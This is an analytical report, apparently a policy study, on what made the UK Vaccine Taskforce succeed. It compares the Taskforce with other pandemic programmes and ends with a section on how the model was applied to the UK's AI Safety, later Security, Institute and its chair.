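Bingham replied that a successful vaccination campaign does not stop people without a working immune system from catching the virus. Someone about to have a bone marrow transplant would still be in danger. She also saw no reason to treat the drug differently from the vaccines, which the Taskforce had bought at risk and paid for in stages. In her view, the government had decided it was cheaper to let these patients keep shielding at home and treat them if they became infected.

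She was probably right that cost mattered to some of the people involved, since Van-Tam told the Inquiry that cost-effectiveness was perfectly rational to consider. His point is fair, and the Taskforce's own business cases weighed costs against benefits. Buying nothing is harder to defend, because an order for 50,000 doses, with most of the payment due only if the drug worked, would have been a small risk by the standards of the vaccine programme and would have given the most vulnerable patients a chance of early protection.

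The Taskforce could not win the argument over Evusheld by being fast or by knowing the industry. It could find a drug and negotiate a price, but it depended on DHSC to say which patients should have the drug. The same had been true of vaccines. In May 2020 the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises the health secretary, told the Taskforce to plan for about 30 million vulnerable people, and the Taskforce bought vaccine for them. This time, the medical advice was against Evusheld. Bingham spoke to Whitty and disagreed with him, but accepted that it was not her job to tell the chief medical officer how to manage public health.

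### Who was left out

One of the two main complaints about the Taskforce's unusual structure concerned accountability. An unelected investor set the strategy and reported to the prime minister, while a minister and a permanent secretary had to answer for the results. The Treasury's worry in July 2020 about its duty to Parliament was a version of this complaint. Jones replied that BEIS had sped up existing procedures wherever it could, and that ministers and the permanent secretary had agreed to any new ones. The ministerial panel addressed the complaint well for large purchases, because the people who made the decisions were also answerable for them. It did less to settle who was responsible for the strategy, or for a decision by the Taskforce not to put a vaccine forward.

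The other complaint was that the Taskforce excluded people who would have to live with its decisions. This lay behind Public Health England's objection to the make-up of the senior boards. Part of the reply is that the Taskforce was not responsible for running the vaccinations. On the July 2020 chart, DHSC, Public Health England and the NHS had their own boards for that, and one of the Taskforce's six workstreams dealt with deployment. But once the Taskforce had agreed to buy a vaccine that was hard to deploy, a separate board could do little about it.

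Bingham complained of the opposite, that too many people were involved. She had set up the steering group's morning meetings so its members could tell one another what they were doing. More and more officials asked to join, until the meetings became a way of reporting to the rest of government and she no longer knew how many people were listening. She said many who wanted a say were not qualified to have one. That was no doubt true of some, but Public Health England knew more about giving vaccines than anyone on her steering group, except possibly Van-Tam.

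The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also had little part in setting up the Taskforce, although they ran their own health services. Jones put this down to the speed of the work and the Taskforce's small staff at the beginning. The Taskforce later agreed with each government to buy vaccines on its behalf, and organised how the doses were shared out.

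## A temporary body and what it left behind

According to Jones, the Taskforce was always going to be temporary. That suited buying vaccines, which had an obvious end, but it was a poor fit for the third objective, because building up the UK's capacity to develop, make and supply vaccines would take many years.

### What the time limit bought and cost

The unit lasted about two and a half years, but few of its leaders stayed that long. Bingham served seven months, and Dix spent six as interim chair. The closest thing the unit had to a deadline was the end of its first budget in December 2022, so the time limit people felt in 2020 was mostly the one on Bingham's appointment.

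Because it offered short terms, the Taskforce could recruit people who would have refused a permanent job. Bingham is the clearest example, because she had obligations to her investors. C4X is also unlikely to have lent Dix to the government permanently.

A time limit probably also made officials more willing to make exceptions. The Treasury worries about setting precedents, and a higher spending limit sets a weaker precedent when it goes to a unit that is going to close. But the emergency might have persuaded the Treasury even without a time limit.

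The argument that a time limit kept the Taskforce focused is weaker. Jones thought that adding treatments to its work in May 2020 would have spread its leaders too thinly and caused significant delays. That supports giving a body a narrow job, which a permanent body can also have, although permanent bodies tend to take on new duties once they have finished the old ones.

The main loss was the knowledge and contacts that people took with them when they left. Bingham left in the month the NHS gave its first doses. Divya Chadha Manek, who led the work on clinical trials, left in September 2021, and a national research programme closed her part of the work two months later. Jones said it was no longer needed because companies were by then routinely using the improved trial network. That may be true of the network, but while BEIS could keep contracts and minutes, it could not keep an investor's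 long acquaintance with the people running the companies.

The government tried to limit the loss. A team started planning the handover in spring 2022, and ministers announced it on 15 June. In October the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which protects the country against infectious diseases, took over vaccine supply. The Office for Life Sciences took over the work on British manufacturing and reorganised itself to keep some of the Taskforce's methods.

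In 2020 the Taskforce could offer Novavax or Valneva an order and help with a factory in the same negotiation. After the split in October 2022, two organisations had to cooperate to make such an offer.

### The factories

In its 2023 review, the UK government assessed the Taskforce's third objective only by its contribution to the original pandemic response. It left the long-term part to separate monitoring, so the review's conclusions do not cover the capacity that was meant to last.

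| Site | Main public spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Biomedica, Oxford | Equipment and clean rooms | Made the active ingredient for over 76 million AstraZeneca doses |
| Wockhardt, Wrexham | £42 million to reserve a line for 18 months | Filled vials with over 87 million AstraZeneca doses |
| Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre (VMIC), Oxfordshire | About £205 million | Sold unfinished in 2022 |
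| Braintree, Essex | £127 million approved in 2020 | Made no Covid-19 vaccine; now develops cell and gene therapies |
| Centre for Process Innovation, Darlington | £10.65 million for an RNA centre | Lost both its planned vaccine projects; now helps companies develop RNA products |

The sites that mattered in the pandemic already existed and only had to be equipped or reserved. Other private plants also helped, including Cobra Biologics in Staffordshire, which made some of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and Thermo Fisher in Swindon, which worked with Pfizer on filling vials. Even so, the UK had imported 62% of its Covid-19 vaccine supply by February 2022. Another 34.4%, all AstraZeneca's, was made entirely in Britain, and the rest was made partly there.

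VMIC was the most expensive of the five. The government gave it £65 million in 2018. In spring 2020 BEIS added £93 million to finish the building sooner and make it large enough to supply the whole population, and another £47 million that December.

By October 2021 the building was still unfinished and over budget. VMIC had planned to make AstraZeneca's vaccine there, but by then the UK preferred mRNA vaccines, which the plant could not have made. The board of the company that ran the project decided not to ask for more public money, and in April 2022 it sold the site to Catalent, an American contract manufacturer. Catalent said it would spend £120 million to finish and equip the plant and expected to employ more than 400 people there. In her statement, signed in September 2024, Jones still wrote of the plant's completion as a future event.

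The project was still of some use, since its early equipment went into Oxford Biomedica's plant, where VMIC could also train staff. The sale is defensible because Oxford Biomedica could already make the same type of vaccine, and the country's gap was in mRNA. But nobody knows which type the next pandemic will require, and VMIC was originally meant to help companies turn new vaccines into products. Jones said the UK might not need a replacement because it had invested in other innovation centres. She said she could not comment on whether the sale had left the country better prepared.

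Braintree and Darlington had similar luck. Officials first approached the Darlington centre about making Imperial College London's vaccine, which the Taskforce dropped, and then about CureVac's, which did badly in trials. Braintree was also waiting for CureVac's vaccine. Braintree had always planned to move into cell and gene therapy after the pandemic, and it did so earlier than expected. The government kept step-in rights at both sites, which let it use them in a health emergency, for ten years in Darlington's case.

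The Taskforce could not cancel a half-converted factory the way it could cancel a vaccine order when it no longer needed the doses. Some of its choices were bound to be wrong. Three out of five is a poor result for the pandemic itself, but the sites at Braintree and Darlington still have some value as preparation for a later one, provided their staff and equipment stay in use.

### The proposal for a National Vaccines Agency

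The Taskforce saw at the end of 2020 that its closure would leave a gap. Its paper *VTF Recommendations*, marked "not for publication", proposed a permanent successor, the National Vaccines Agency. It would have been an executive agency of BEIS, a body with its own management that carries out work for a department. An independent chair with industrial experience would have led its board.

The agency would have had these jobs:

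- looking after vaccine manufacturing, supply chains and stockpiles;
- overseeing the country's capacity for clinical trials;
- attracting companies with new vaccines and helping them develop;
- passing warnings about new diseases to manufacturers;
- influencing how UKRI spent its research budget on vaccines.

It would also have carried out the rest of the paper's recommendations. One was to keep the register of trial volunteers, which then listed 350,000 people, 94% of whom were willing to hear about research unrelated to Covid-19. The paper also recommended a centre for vaccines that people could swallow or inhale, and a plant to make antibodies in bulk for the half a million people whom vaccines could not protect. Another recommendation was for science, technology, engineering and mathematics graduates to make up half of the civil service, because the Taskforce had struggled with staff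 who knew little about science or industry.

The proposal had some public support. Research Professional News reported that Richard Sykes's review, which Bingham had commissioned, called for "a permanent ecosystem" to develop, make and supply vaccines. The unpublished paper used the same words, so Sykes and the Taskforce should probably count as one opinion. Bingham said at the time that the UK was already much better prepared for another pandemic. Dix was more guarded, saying the UK still had to "finish the task" of building the infrastructure to make vaccines at scale.

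A permanent agency would have had problems of its own. The Vaccine Taskforce admitted that its pace would be hard to reproduce in peacetime. It also warned that a sterile factory cannot sit idle until it is needed, because trained staff need work and the equipment needs constant checking. The best experts may likewise not want to spend ten quiet years at an agency waiting for an emergency. A permanent agency would not necessarily have been stable either, since the government broke up BEIS, its intended home, in February 2023.

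### What the government did instead

The government funded the work for a time but did not create the agency. The Taskforce set up a directorate for British manufacturing in April 2021, and that autumn's Spending Review allocated it £429.5 million. The aim was to improve the country's capacity by 2025, especially in mRNA, and to spread it over several sites so that one failure could not stop supply. According to the business case, if other countries blocked exports, the UK could make only viral vector and protein vaccines, and could not make enough of them.

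BEIS approved the business case in February 2022, and the Treasury then released £94.5 million for particular projects. Of this, £63 million went to Braintree and £10.65 million to Darlington. Croda, a British chemicals company, got about £16 million to make the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, and £4.7 million went to training. Some of this may not have been new money, since the training figure matches a grant the Taskforce made in 2020.

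In January 2023, about four months after the Taskforce closed, the business secretary, Grant Shapps, decided not to spend the uncommitted part of the budget on further vaccine projects. With the Treasury's agreement, he took £88 million out of the budget for the following financial year and £80 million out of the budget for the year after, together about two-fifths of the original allocation. BEIS was under heavy pressure to pay for energy and climate commitments.

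A surviving Taskforce might not have saved the money, because Shapps and the Treasury would still have controlled the funds. But by then there was no chair with direct access to the prime minister to fight for the money. In November 2023 the government promised £520 million, over three times what Shapps had moved, though this was for life sciences manufacturing in general, not just vaccines.

The largest gap was in mRNA, and a deal with Moderna was the main attempt to fill it. In 2020 the Taskforce had thought that Moderna and Pfizer were unlikely ever to manufacture in the UK. In June 2022 the government announced that Moderna would open a research and manufacturing centre there, and in December it announced a ten-year partnership that would give the UK access to the company's vaccines for Covid-19 and other respiratory diseases. This was a gain, and it combined supply and manufacturing,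 which the government had split between organisations two months earlier. But it also made the UK dependent on one company for much of its mRNA capacity, which the manufacturing programme had wanted to avoid.

Plans to invest in vaccine plants can easily fall through. In March 2024 AstraZeneca said it intended to invest £450 million in its plant in Speke, Liverpool, but it dropped the plan in January 2025. One of its reasons was that the new government had offered less support than the previous one.

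Bingham and Dix have both said that the government forgot the lesson of the Taskforce, and events since 2020 explain much of their frustration. They wanted one body with a chair from industry, but the government divided the work between UKHSA and the Office for Life Sciences. The new centre for vaccine delivery proposed in the unpublished paper was to include VMIC, but within a year and a half Catalent owned VMIC. None of the £94.5 million went to an antibody plant.

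Jones gave the government's side. She made the modest claim that the Taskforce's recommendations had "influenced proposals for further work", and said that its functions now had permanent homes. She pointed to newer investments, including £45 million for research on making advanced medicines and £12 million for a university-led hub on vaccine manufacturing. The government had also copied the Taskforce's leadership model in five "healthcare missions", programmes on major public health problems, each chaired by an independent expert.

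The government's answer is stronger on facilities than on leadership. It had reasonable grounds for giving up VMIC, and the Moderna deal went further than the Taskforce had thought possible. But DHSC and UKHSA lead on pandemic preparedness while the Office for Life Sciences handles manufacturing, so the work still lacks the single owner that the Taskforce recommended.

### The Inquiry's advisory panel

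In April 2026 Hallett recommended a pharmaceutical expert advisory panel to oversee the UK's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and treatments. She also said plans for the next pandemic should allow the government to set up specialist taskforces quickly. The UK would then have a small permanent group, with a temporary unit added in an emergency.

This arrangement deals with the main weakness of a temporary body, because the panel could keep up contacts with industry and know whom to recruit. It would also cover treatments, which the National Vaccines Agency would mostly have left out. But the agency would have had staff to carry out its plans, whereas an advisory panel depends on other people to act on its recommendations, as the Taskforce's first advisory board did. Members who still worked for drug companies would also have conflicts of interest for as long as they served.

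The government replied six months later, on 16 October, with the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026), published jointly with the Cabinet Office. It covers all five of Hallett's recommendations and sets out what the government has done and where it will do more. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), last updated in November 2026, links to a public dashboard for tracking progress.

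Eight days before the response, ministers had announced £33.2 million for eight vaccine projects against deadly diseases, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *£33.2m to protect public from future epidemics and pandemics* (2026). Britain was already good at developing vaccines in 2020. Hallett warned that research is "only one side of the equation" and that the country must also be able to regulate, make and distribute vaccines quickly.

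## Did these traits cause the success?

The Taskforce's design can explain only part of the UK's success in vaccinating people early. Companies had to develop vaccines that worked, the government had to secure some of the first doses, the regulator had to approve the vaccines, and the health services had to give them to people. The Taskforce was mainly responsible for securing doses. It also helped with trials and factories, but it had no say in approval and did not run the vaccinations.

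### Rival explanations

Oxford's scientists had laid the groundwork for their vaccine before the Taskforce existed. According to the UK government's review, the state began funding their vaccine technology in 2016 and their work on Covid-19 in March 2020, at a total cost of over £88 million. The scientists had already tested the same carrier virus in a vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, so they had a head start in January 2020.

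British money had even less to do with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The pandemic offered drug companies an enormous market, and many began developing and even manufacturing vaccines before they had a contract or an approval. Pfizer paid for its own share of the work and declined American government funding for it. The UK's order of 40 million doses was about 3% of the 1.3 billion the two companies planned to make in 2021, so they would very probably have made the vaccine without it.

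The virus also turned out to be easier to vaccinate against than it might have been. If targeting the spike protein had not worked, all seven vaccines the Taskforce bought would have failed, even with the same chair and contracts.

Delivery is another possible cause of the success. Starmer (2026), responding to the Inquiry as prime minister, credited the life sciences sector, health services that could reach the whole population, and the dedication of their staff. A single buyer supplied the vaccine, but four separate health services delivered it, and all four did well. By July 2021, according to Hallett, almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose, as had about 90% in Scotland and Wales and nearly 82% in Northern Ireland.

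That could count in favour of either the health services or the Taskforce. But the government's review reports that England's stock of vaccine was never much larger than its campaign needed. If so, supply set the pace of vaccination for much of the time, and securing doses was the Taskforce's job. The rival explanations are better at explaining why the vaccines existed than why the UK had so many doses in early 2021.

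### The Inquiry's account

In April 2026 Hallett named six foundations of the vaccine success:

- decades of research around the world, including work on mRNA that scientists had often intended for cancer vaccines;
- the UK's science and its system for running clinical trials;
- existing networks, such as the UK Vaccine Network;
- the temporary taskforces, "in particular the Vaccine Taskforce";
- the government's willingness to fund vaccines at risk;
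- the regulator's new approach to authorising vaccines, in partnership with the industry.

The first three of the six items on Hallett's list were in place before 2020. The Taskforce was the fourth, and it also carried out much of the fifth. Hallett did not rank the items, so her list doesn't show how much difference the Taskforce made compared with, say, the regulator.

She also said more about what taskforces do than about how to design them. She wanted them to bring expertise together and act decisively, but in her statement she did not credit an outside chair or a direct line to the prime minister.

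The government's review gave a different list: the mix of expertise from the civil service, business and universities; close work with suppliers; quick decisions with proper oversight; spending on studies; and attention from senior leaders. It put buying at risk under "other factors", even though the whole portfolio depended on that policy. Officials explaining a success also tend to attribute it to what officials did.

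According to the review, the prime minister held weekly meetings on vaccine supply and deployment during the pandemic, and the health secretary met the programme's senior leaders every day. The programme could therefore get ministers' attention without relying on the chair's private access to the prime minister, at least once there were vaccines to deliver.

### Three ways of buying vaccines

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, on 15 May 2020, the day before Bingham's appointment became formal. Its chief adviser was Moncef Slaoui, who had run GSK's vaccine business, and its chief operating officer was Gustave Perna, a four-star army general. The health and defence departments ran it jointly, and by late 2020 it had a budget of about $18 billion.

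The UK bought all six vaccines that Operation Warp Speed backed, plus Valneva's. Since the two teams chose almost the same vaccines, the evidence probably guided them more than one person's skill at picking companies. The teams were not fully independent, because each could see what the other was buying, and American money made some companies a safer choice for other buyers. Still, the overlap makes it harder to argue that the UK would have chosen badly without Bingham, though it suggests that the UK needed someone with her kind of knowledge.

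The EU had no equivalent of Bingham or Slaoui. Officials at the European Commission negotiated on behalf of the member states, whose representatives sat on a steering board. Even so, by the end of 2020 the EU had contracts for six vaccines, five of them also in the British portfolio. It had set aside up to €2.7 billion, or about £5 per person, mostly for down payments. The UK made upfront payments of £914 million, or about £14 per person.

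#### Where the UK's lead came from

The UK's lead in starting vaccination came from its regulator.

| | Approved Pfizer-BioNTech | Gave first doses | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2 December 2020 | 8 December | 6 |
| US | 11 December 2020 | 14 December | 3 |
| EU | 21 December 2020 | 27 December | 6 |

The UK approved the vaccine and started using it 19 days before the EU. It approved the vaccine nine days before the US but started using it only six days before. Earlier contracts may have helped by ensuring doses were ready, but the EU and the US also had doses ready within days of approval. The British regulator used an emergency power that EU law gave to every member state, while the other countries chose to wait for a fuller joint approval.

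The speed of the vaccination campaign that followed is a separate question. By the end of March 2021 the UK had given a first dose to about 46% of its people, compared with about 30% in the US and 12% in the EU. Part of the difference came from the UK's decision on 30 December 2020 to allow up to 12 weeks between doses, instead of three or four, so that more people could have a first dose sooner.

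By a rough calculation, dosing policy explains about a quarter of the UK's lead over the EU in first doses. By the end of March the UK had given about 53 doses for every 100 people, and 87% of those were first doses, compared with about 70% in the EU. Had the UK divided its doses as the EU did, about 37% of its people would have had a first dose, rather than about 46%. That difference accounts for about 9 of the 34 percentage points between the UK and the EU. By the same method, dosing policy explains about two-thirds of the UK's lead over the US.

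Most of the remaining gap with the EU came from differences in supply, particularly of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which made up about 20 million of the 36 million doses the UK had given by then. The EU, with nearly seven times as many people, had received only about 30 million AstraZeneca doses, a quarter of what it was expecting.

The UK's preliminary deal with AstraZeneca is a better explanation for this than its binding contract, which it signed no earlier than the EU signed its own. Pascal Soriot, AstraZeneca's chief executive, said in January 2021 that the UK had reached its agreement three months before the EU, and that this had given the company three extra months to fix problems in the British supply chain. The terms of the preliminary deal were set before Bingham's appointment, but the manufacturing experts in her Taskforce helped to make it succeed.

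Joint buying did delay the EU. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands reached their own preliminary deal with AstraZeneca on 13 June 2020, then handed the negotiations to the Commission, which took another two months. This supports the British decision to buy alone, but that decision was up to ministers, and any government department could have carried it out.

#### Israel and Canada

Contract dates alone are a poor guide to how quickly countries vaccinated, as Israel's case in the UK government's comparison shows. Israel signed with Pfizer on 13 November 2020, two days after the EU, but by the end of January it had given a first dose to about a third of its people, more than twice the British share. It had offered Pfizer data on how the vaccine worked across a whole population in exchange for fast deliveries.

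Canada signed with Pfizer on 5 August, three months before the EU, yet at the end of the following March its vaccination coverage was about the same as the EU's. It had no factories making Covid vaccines and had to wait for deliveries from abroad. What a country could offer the seller and where the factories were seem to have mattered at least as much as when the country signed.

The American programme also shows why delivery should be judged separately from purchasing, since a programme can buy vaccines well and still be slow to administer them. Operation Warp Speed aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020. About 2.8 million had received a dose by then, although the government had distributed over 12 million doses. State governments ran the vaccinations and had received little money to prepare.

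### The taskforces for drugs

The British government ran two other taskforces for Covid-19 medicines. They come closest to a controlled comparison because they operated in the same country and pandemic, with many of the same officials. Both were directorates within DHSC (Taylor, 2025, *Witness Statement of Charlotte Taylor*). Taylor, a career civil servant, ran the first and later both.

The Therapeutics Taskforce began work in April 2020. It had no outside chair. Taylor reported to a director general and worked closely with Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer. Her team looked first at drugs that doctors already used for other conditions, because trials of those could start at once.

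One of them, the common anti-inflammatory drug dexamethasone, worked very well. On 16 June 2020 the RECOVERY trial, run from Oxford University, announced that it reduced deaths among hospital patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. Hallett cited an estimate that it had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021. The trial's scientists deserve most of the credit. The taskforce prepared with them for the result so that the NHS could act on it quickly. None of this required a venture capitalist, a portfolio bought before anyone knew what would work, or direct access to the prime minister, because the drug already existed and cost very little.

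New drugs were harder. John Bell, an Oxford professor on the Vaccine Taskforce's first advisory board, told MPs that he had suggested an antivirals taskforce to Patrick Vallance, partly as insurance in case something went wrong with the vaccines (Research Professional News, *Experts identify antiviral drugs and testing system as weak link*). The government set one up in April 2021, chaired by Eddie Gray, a former drug company executive. Boris Johnson asked it to make at least two oral antiviral drugs available by that winter.

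It met the target, with molnupiravir in November 2021 and Pfizer's combination of nirmatrelvir and ritonavir in February 2022. Taylor thought having an outside chair gave the programme "considerable freedom" in its strategy. But this taskforce copied only part of the model. It had several candidates to choose from, and at least one, from Roche and Atea, failed in trials. It did not pay in advance to build up supply before the results were in, as the Vaccine Taskforce had. It reserved drugs at an agreed price and bought them only once the regulator had approved them.

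Money was another difference. Lawyers for Clinically Vulnerable Families told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Sajid Javid, health secretary from June 2021, had described the vaccine budget as almost unlimited. Antivirals had no overall budget, so he had to ask the Treasury to approve each purchase, and its officials questioned the clinical case. Javid was describing a period when people already knew that vaccines worked, whereas Bingham had spent the summer of 2020 arguing for a budget. Taylor also said that vaccines had received more resources and more attention from ministers.

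The campaigners concluded that the work on treatments would have gone better with the independence and appetite for risk that the vaccine effort had. They may be right, but the science of treatments was also harder. The same lawyers quoted Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, as saying that medicine is much weaker on antivirals than on vaccines or antibodies.

The American experience supports the same conclusion. Operation Warp Speed covered treatments as well as vaccines, under the same leaders. Yet around the start of 2021, soon after the US had authorised two vaccines, PrEP4All's *Toward a Comprehensive and Coordinated COVID-19 Research Agenda* said that coordinated work on treatments, tests and prevention had "lagged sorely behind". If treatments fell behind even with the same people in charge, the difference probably lay in the science, or in the priority governments gave to vaccines.

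### NHS Test and Trace

Test and Trace had the two traits of the Vaccine Taskforce that people mention most often, an outside chair and a direct line to the prime minister. The government created it in May 2020 to test people for Covid-19 in England and trace their contacts. Its chair, Dido Harding, had run the telecoms company TalkTalk. She already chaired a national NHS body, so she was less of an outsider to the state than Bingham. She also had less relevant expertise, with no background in laboratories or infectious disease.

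Test and Trace had far more money than the Taskforce. The government allotted it £37 billion over two years, of which it spent more than £25 billion. In 2021 the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, found that it "has not achieved its main objective" of helping people return to a more normal life, as The Canary reported. The committee also criticised its reliance on contractors, who cost an average of £1,100 a day. It sent out 691 million rapid tests, but people reported results for only 14% of them, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Test and Trace*. People may have used many of the others and acted on the results, but nobody knows how many.

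According to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the business case justified the cost partly by the prospect of avoiding a second national lockdown, but England went on to have a second and a third.

In its defence, Test and Trace built a very large testing system from almost nothing, and it inherited some of its problems. The UK had a reliable test in January 2020 but so little coordinated laboratory capacity that it stopped most community testing by March, before Harding's appointment. The Inquiry's November 2026 report also blamed a lack of financial and practical support for people told to isolate, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh University, told MPs that half of all cases never entered the system.

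The main difference between the two programmes, which these defences point to, is that the Vaccine Taskforce could succeed through a few hundred people negotiating a small number of contracts, while Test and Trace depended on millions of people getting tested, naming their contacts and staying at home, some without pay. A chair can use access to the prime minister to settle a dispute between departments, but not to make a low-paid worker give up ten days' income. Test and Trace is therefore good evidence that an outside chair with direct access to the prime minister is not enough, but weaker evidence that these traits are useless for buying things.

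### Protective equipment

The purchase of masks, gloves and gowns for health and care workers is a better test of relaxed rules, because it was also emergency buying during a worldwide scramble for supplies. Officials could award contracts without the usual competition, and the army and private firms helped them.

*Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) found that the governments of the UK bought about £14.9 billion of protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. The waste exceeded the £9.35 billion that the Treasury eventually allowed for the Vaccine Taskforce. Hallett accepted that officials had bought equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded, but they did so late and at huge cost.

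The best-known failure was the High Priority Lane, a separate route for offers referred by ministers, MPs and senior officials. Officials meant it to identify the most credible suppliers. Hallett found no corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions to award contracts, but she found that companies in the lane received favourable treatment, and that this tended to help those with connections to the government. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) concludes that the government should never have set up the lane and should not repeat it.

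The vaccine buyers also dealt with companies they knew and ended up with a surplus, but three things protected them. Their specialists could tell a good candidate from a bad one, whereas Hallett found that too few officials had experience of buying healthcare equipment in an emergency, and that those who did had no adequate guide. The Taskforce had about 190 vaccines to consider, all with scientific data behind them, while the equipment buyers faced a flood of offers from companies they often knew nothing about. The Taskforce also usually held back much of the price until a vaccine had worked and been delivered.

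The Taskforce was also lucky. If most of the vaccines had failed, an inquiry might now be criticising it for giving hundreds of millions of pounds to companies its chair had done business with, even though the purchases would have been just as sensible.

### Trait by trait

| Programme | Leadership | Reporting line | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine Taskforce | Venture capitalist, with a civil service director general | Prime minister, and BEIS ministers | £5.2 billion at first, later £9.35 billion | Early supply of vaccines that worked |
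| Operation Warp Speed | Former vaccine executive and an army general | Health and defence departments | About $18 billion by late 2020 | Early supply, slow start to vaccination |
| EU joint buying | Commission officials | Commission and member states | Up to €2.7 billion, mostly for down payments | The same main vaccines, but fewer doses in early 2021 |
| Therapeutics Taskforce | Career civil servant | DHSC | Approved case by case | Helped the NHS adopt dexamethasone quickly |
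| Antivirals Taskforce | Former drug executive, with the same civil servant | DHSC | Approved case by case | Two drugs by February 2022, many doses unused |
| NHS Test and Trace | Businesswoman | Prime minister | £37 billion over two years | Mass testing, but missed its main aim |
| Protective equipment | Officials, with help from the army and business | DHSC | £14.9 billion across the UK | Enough equipment eventually, nearly two-thirds of the spending wasted |

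Buying a portfolio at risk is the trait most likely to have contributed to the success. All three programmes that did it got working vaccines within a year. It is also clear how it could save time and spread risk, and Hallett wanted future plans to include it. But all three programmes were buying vaccines, and a vaccine against this virus turned out to be feasible, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the portfolio.

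The programmes whose staff had industry experience and understood the product made better purchases than the equipment buyers. Test and Trace used contractors heavily but did not gain the same advantage. However, the EU reached a very similar portfolio with a team led by officials, so industry experience may have done more to speed up the work and improve manufacturing than to improve the choice of vaccines.

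Having a chair from outside the civil service looks helpful at most. Test and Trace had one and missed its main aim, while the Therapeutics Taskforce did useful work without one. Bingham, Slaoui and Gray all had long experience of the drug industry. That favours choosing a leader who knows the field, and such a person could in principle be a civil servant.

The line to the prime minister also looks merely helpful. Bingham and Alok Sharma both valued it, and their testimony deserves some weight. But Test and Trace had the same line, Operation Warp Speed managed with two departments in charge, and Bingham's line to the prime minister did not get her the drug Evusheld.

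The cases provide almost no evidence about whether being temporary helped a programme succeed, because nearly all of these programmes were temporary, including the bad ones. They do show that relaxing rules is risky, because it speeds up bad purchases as well as good ones. The Vaccine Taskforce also had quick approvals, but ministers from four departments still examined its large deals.

Seven cases cannot establish much more than this. Adding relaxed rules to the original five traits makes six, each present or absent, which can combine in 64 ways. Most of those combinations never occurred. The programmes had different jobs, so "success" means something different in each row of the table. They also influenced one another. For example, the government set up the Antivirals Taskforce because the Vaccine Taskforce had done well. With so few cases, someone who started from the opposite view could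 find a pattern to support it.

The EU is the most informative comparison, because it bought a similar portfolio of vaccines before knowing whether they would work, but without an outside chair or a single leader to report to. By the end of August 2021 it had fully vaccinated 70% of its adults, not far behind the UK. The traits peculiar to the British model therefore explain a lead of some months at most, and only the part of that lead that was not due to the regulator, the dosing policy and the AstraZeneca deal of spring 2020. Even a few weeks mattered a great deal in the winter of 2021, when the UK was recording more than a thousand deaths a day.

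## Leadership, staff and reporting line at the AI Security Institute

Ministers compared their AI taskforce with the Vaccine Taskforce when they announced its first funding in April 2023, and again when they named its chair in June. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had observed the Vaccine Taskforce closely as chancellor in 2020, when the Treasury was deciding how to pay for vaccines. Since 2023 the AI body's role, name and place in government have changed, and its resemblance to the Vaccine Taskforce has varied.

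### What ministers promised

Ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on huge amounts of data. On 24 April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the unit's start-up money and described its job. The taskforce was to be "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce", with an expert chair, people from government and industry, and a direct reporting line to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Those are three of the five traits people admire in the Vaccine Taskforce. Ministers did not mention the other two, a portfolio and a closing date.

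In April the taskforce's job was still fairly similar to buying vaccines. It was to spend its money on AI infrastructure and on AI for public services, and ministers expected the first pilots within six months. They wanted businesses and public services to adopt AI widely and the UK to have its own "sovereign" capabilities. Safety mattered partly because people would be slow to adopt systems they did not trust.

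By 18 June, in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers had shifted the emphasis to safety research because the UK was about to host an international summit on the subject. They kept the comparison with vaccines and promised that the unit would operate with "the same agility and delegated authority", so that it could make decisions quickly.

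This promise does not quite match how the Taskforce worked. Bingham could only recommend deals to ministers, and the arrangement was quick because of specific rule changes, such as a higher spending limit and a single panel of ministers. Neither the April nor the June announcement listed any such changes or the decisions Hogarth could take himself. Ministers seem to have drawn on the Taskforce's reputation for speed without paying much attention to what made it fast. They also kept the comparison while changing the job, so they probably had in mind a style of working more than a likeness between vaccines and AI.

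The unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce later in 2023. "Frontier" is the usual word for the most advanced AI systems. In November, Sunak launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. The ministerial foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity". That comparison suited an institute better than the vaccine comparison did, because the United States responded to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, partly by creating a permanent space agency.

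In February 2025 the Labour government, elected the previous July, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT (2025) called the change a "reset". According to SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. In under two years, a body that ministers had set up to spread AI through the economy had come to study how people might misuse it. The Vaccine Taskforce's first objective also changed over time, but it was always about supplying vaccines.

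### Ian Hogarth as chair

Hogarth, like Bingham, was an investor from outside government. He knew the AI industry from choosing which companies to back, much as Bingham knew biotech. He founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey of progress in the field. When he took the job, Tech Monitor reported that he told people he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups through Plural.

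Hogarth was also a public critic of how fast companies were developing advanced AI, according to Tech Monitor. Bingham had no similar objection to the vaccine industry, and her job was to help some of its companies succeed. Hogarth's job was to lead a team that looked for dangers in AI companies' products, so a chair with doubts about the industry was a reasonable choice. The companies might have feared that he had already made up his mind if he had not invested his own money in some of them.

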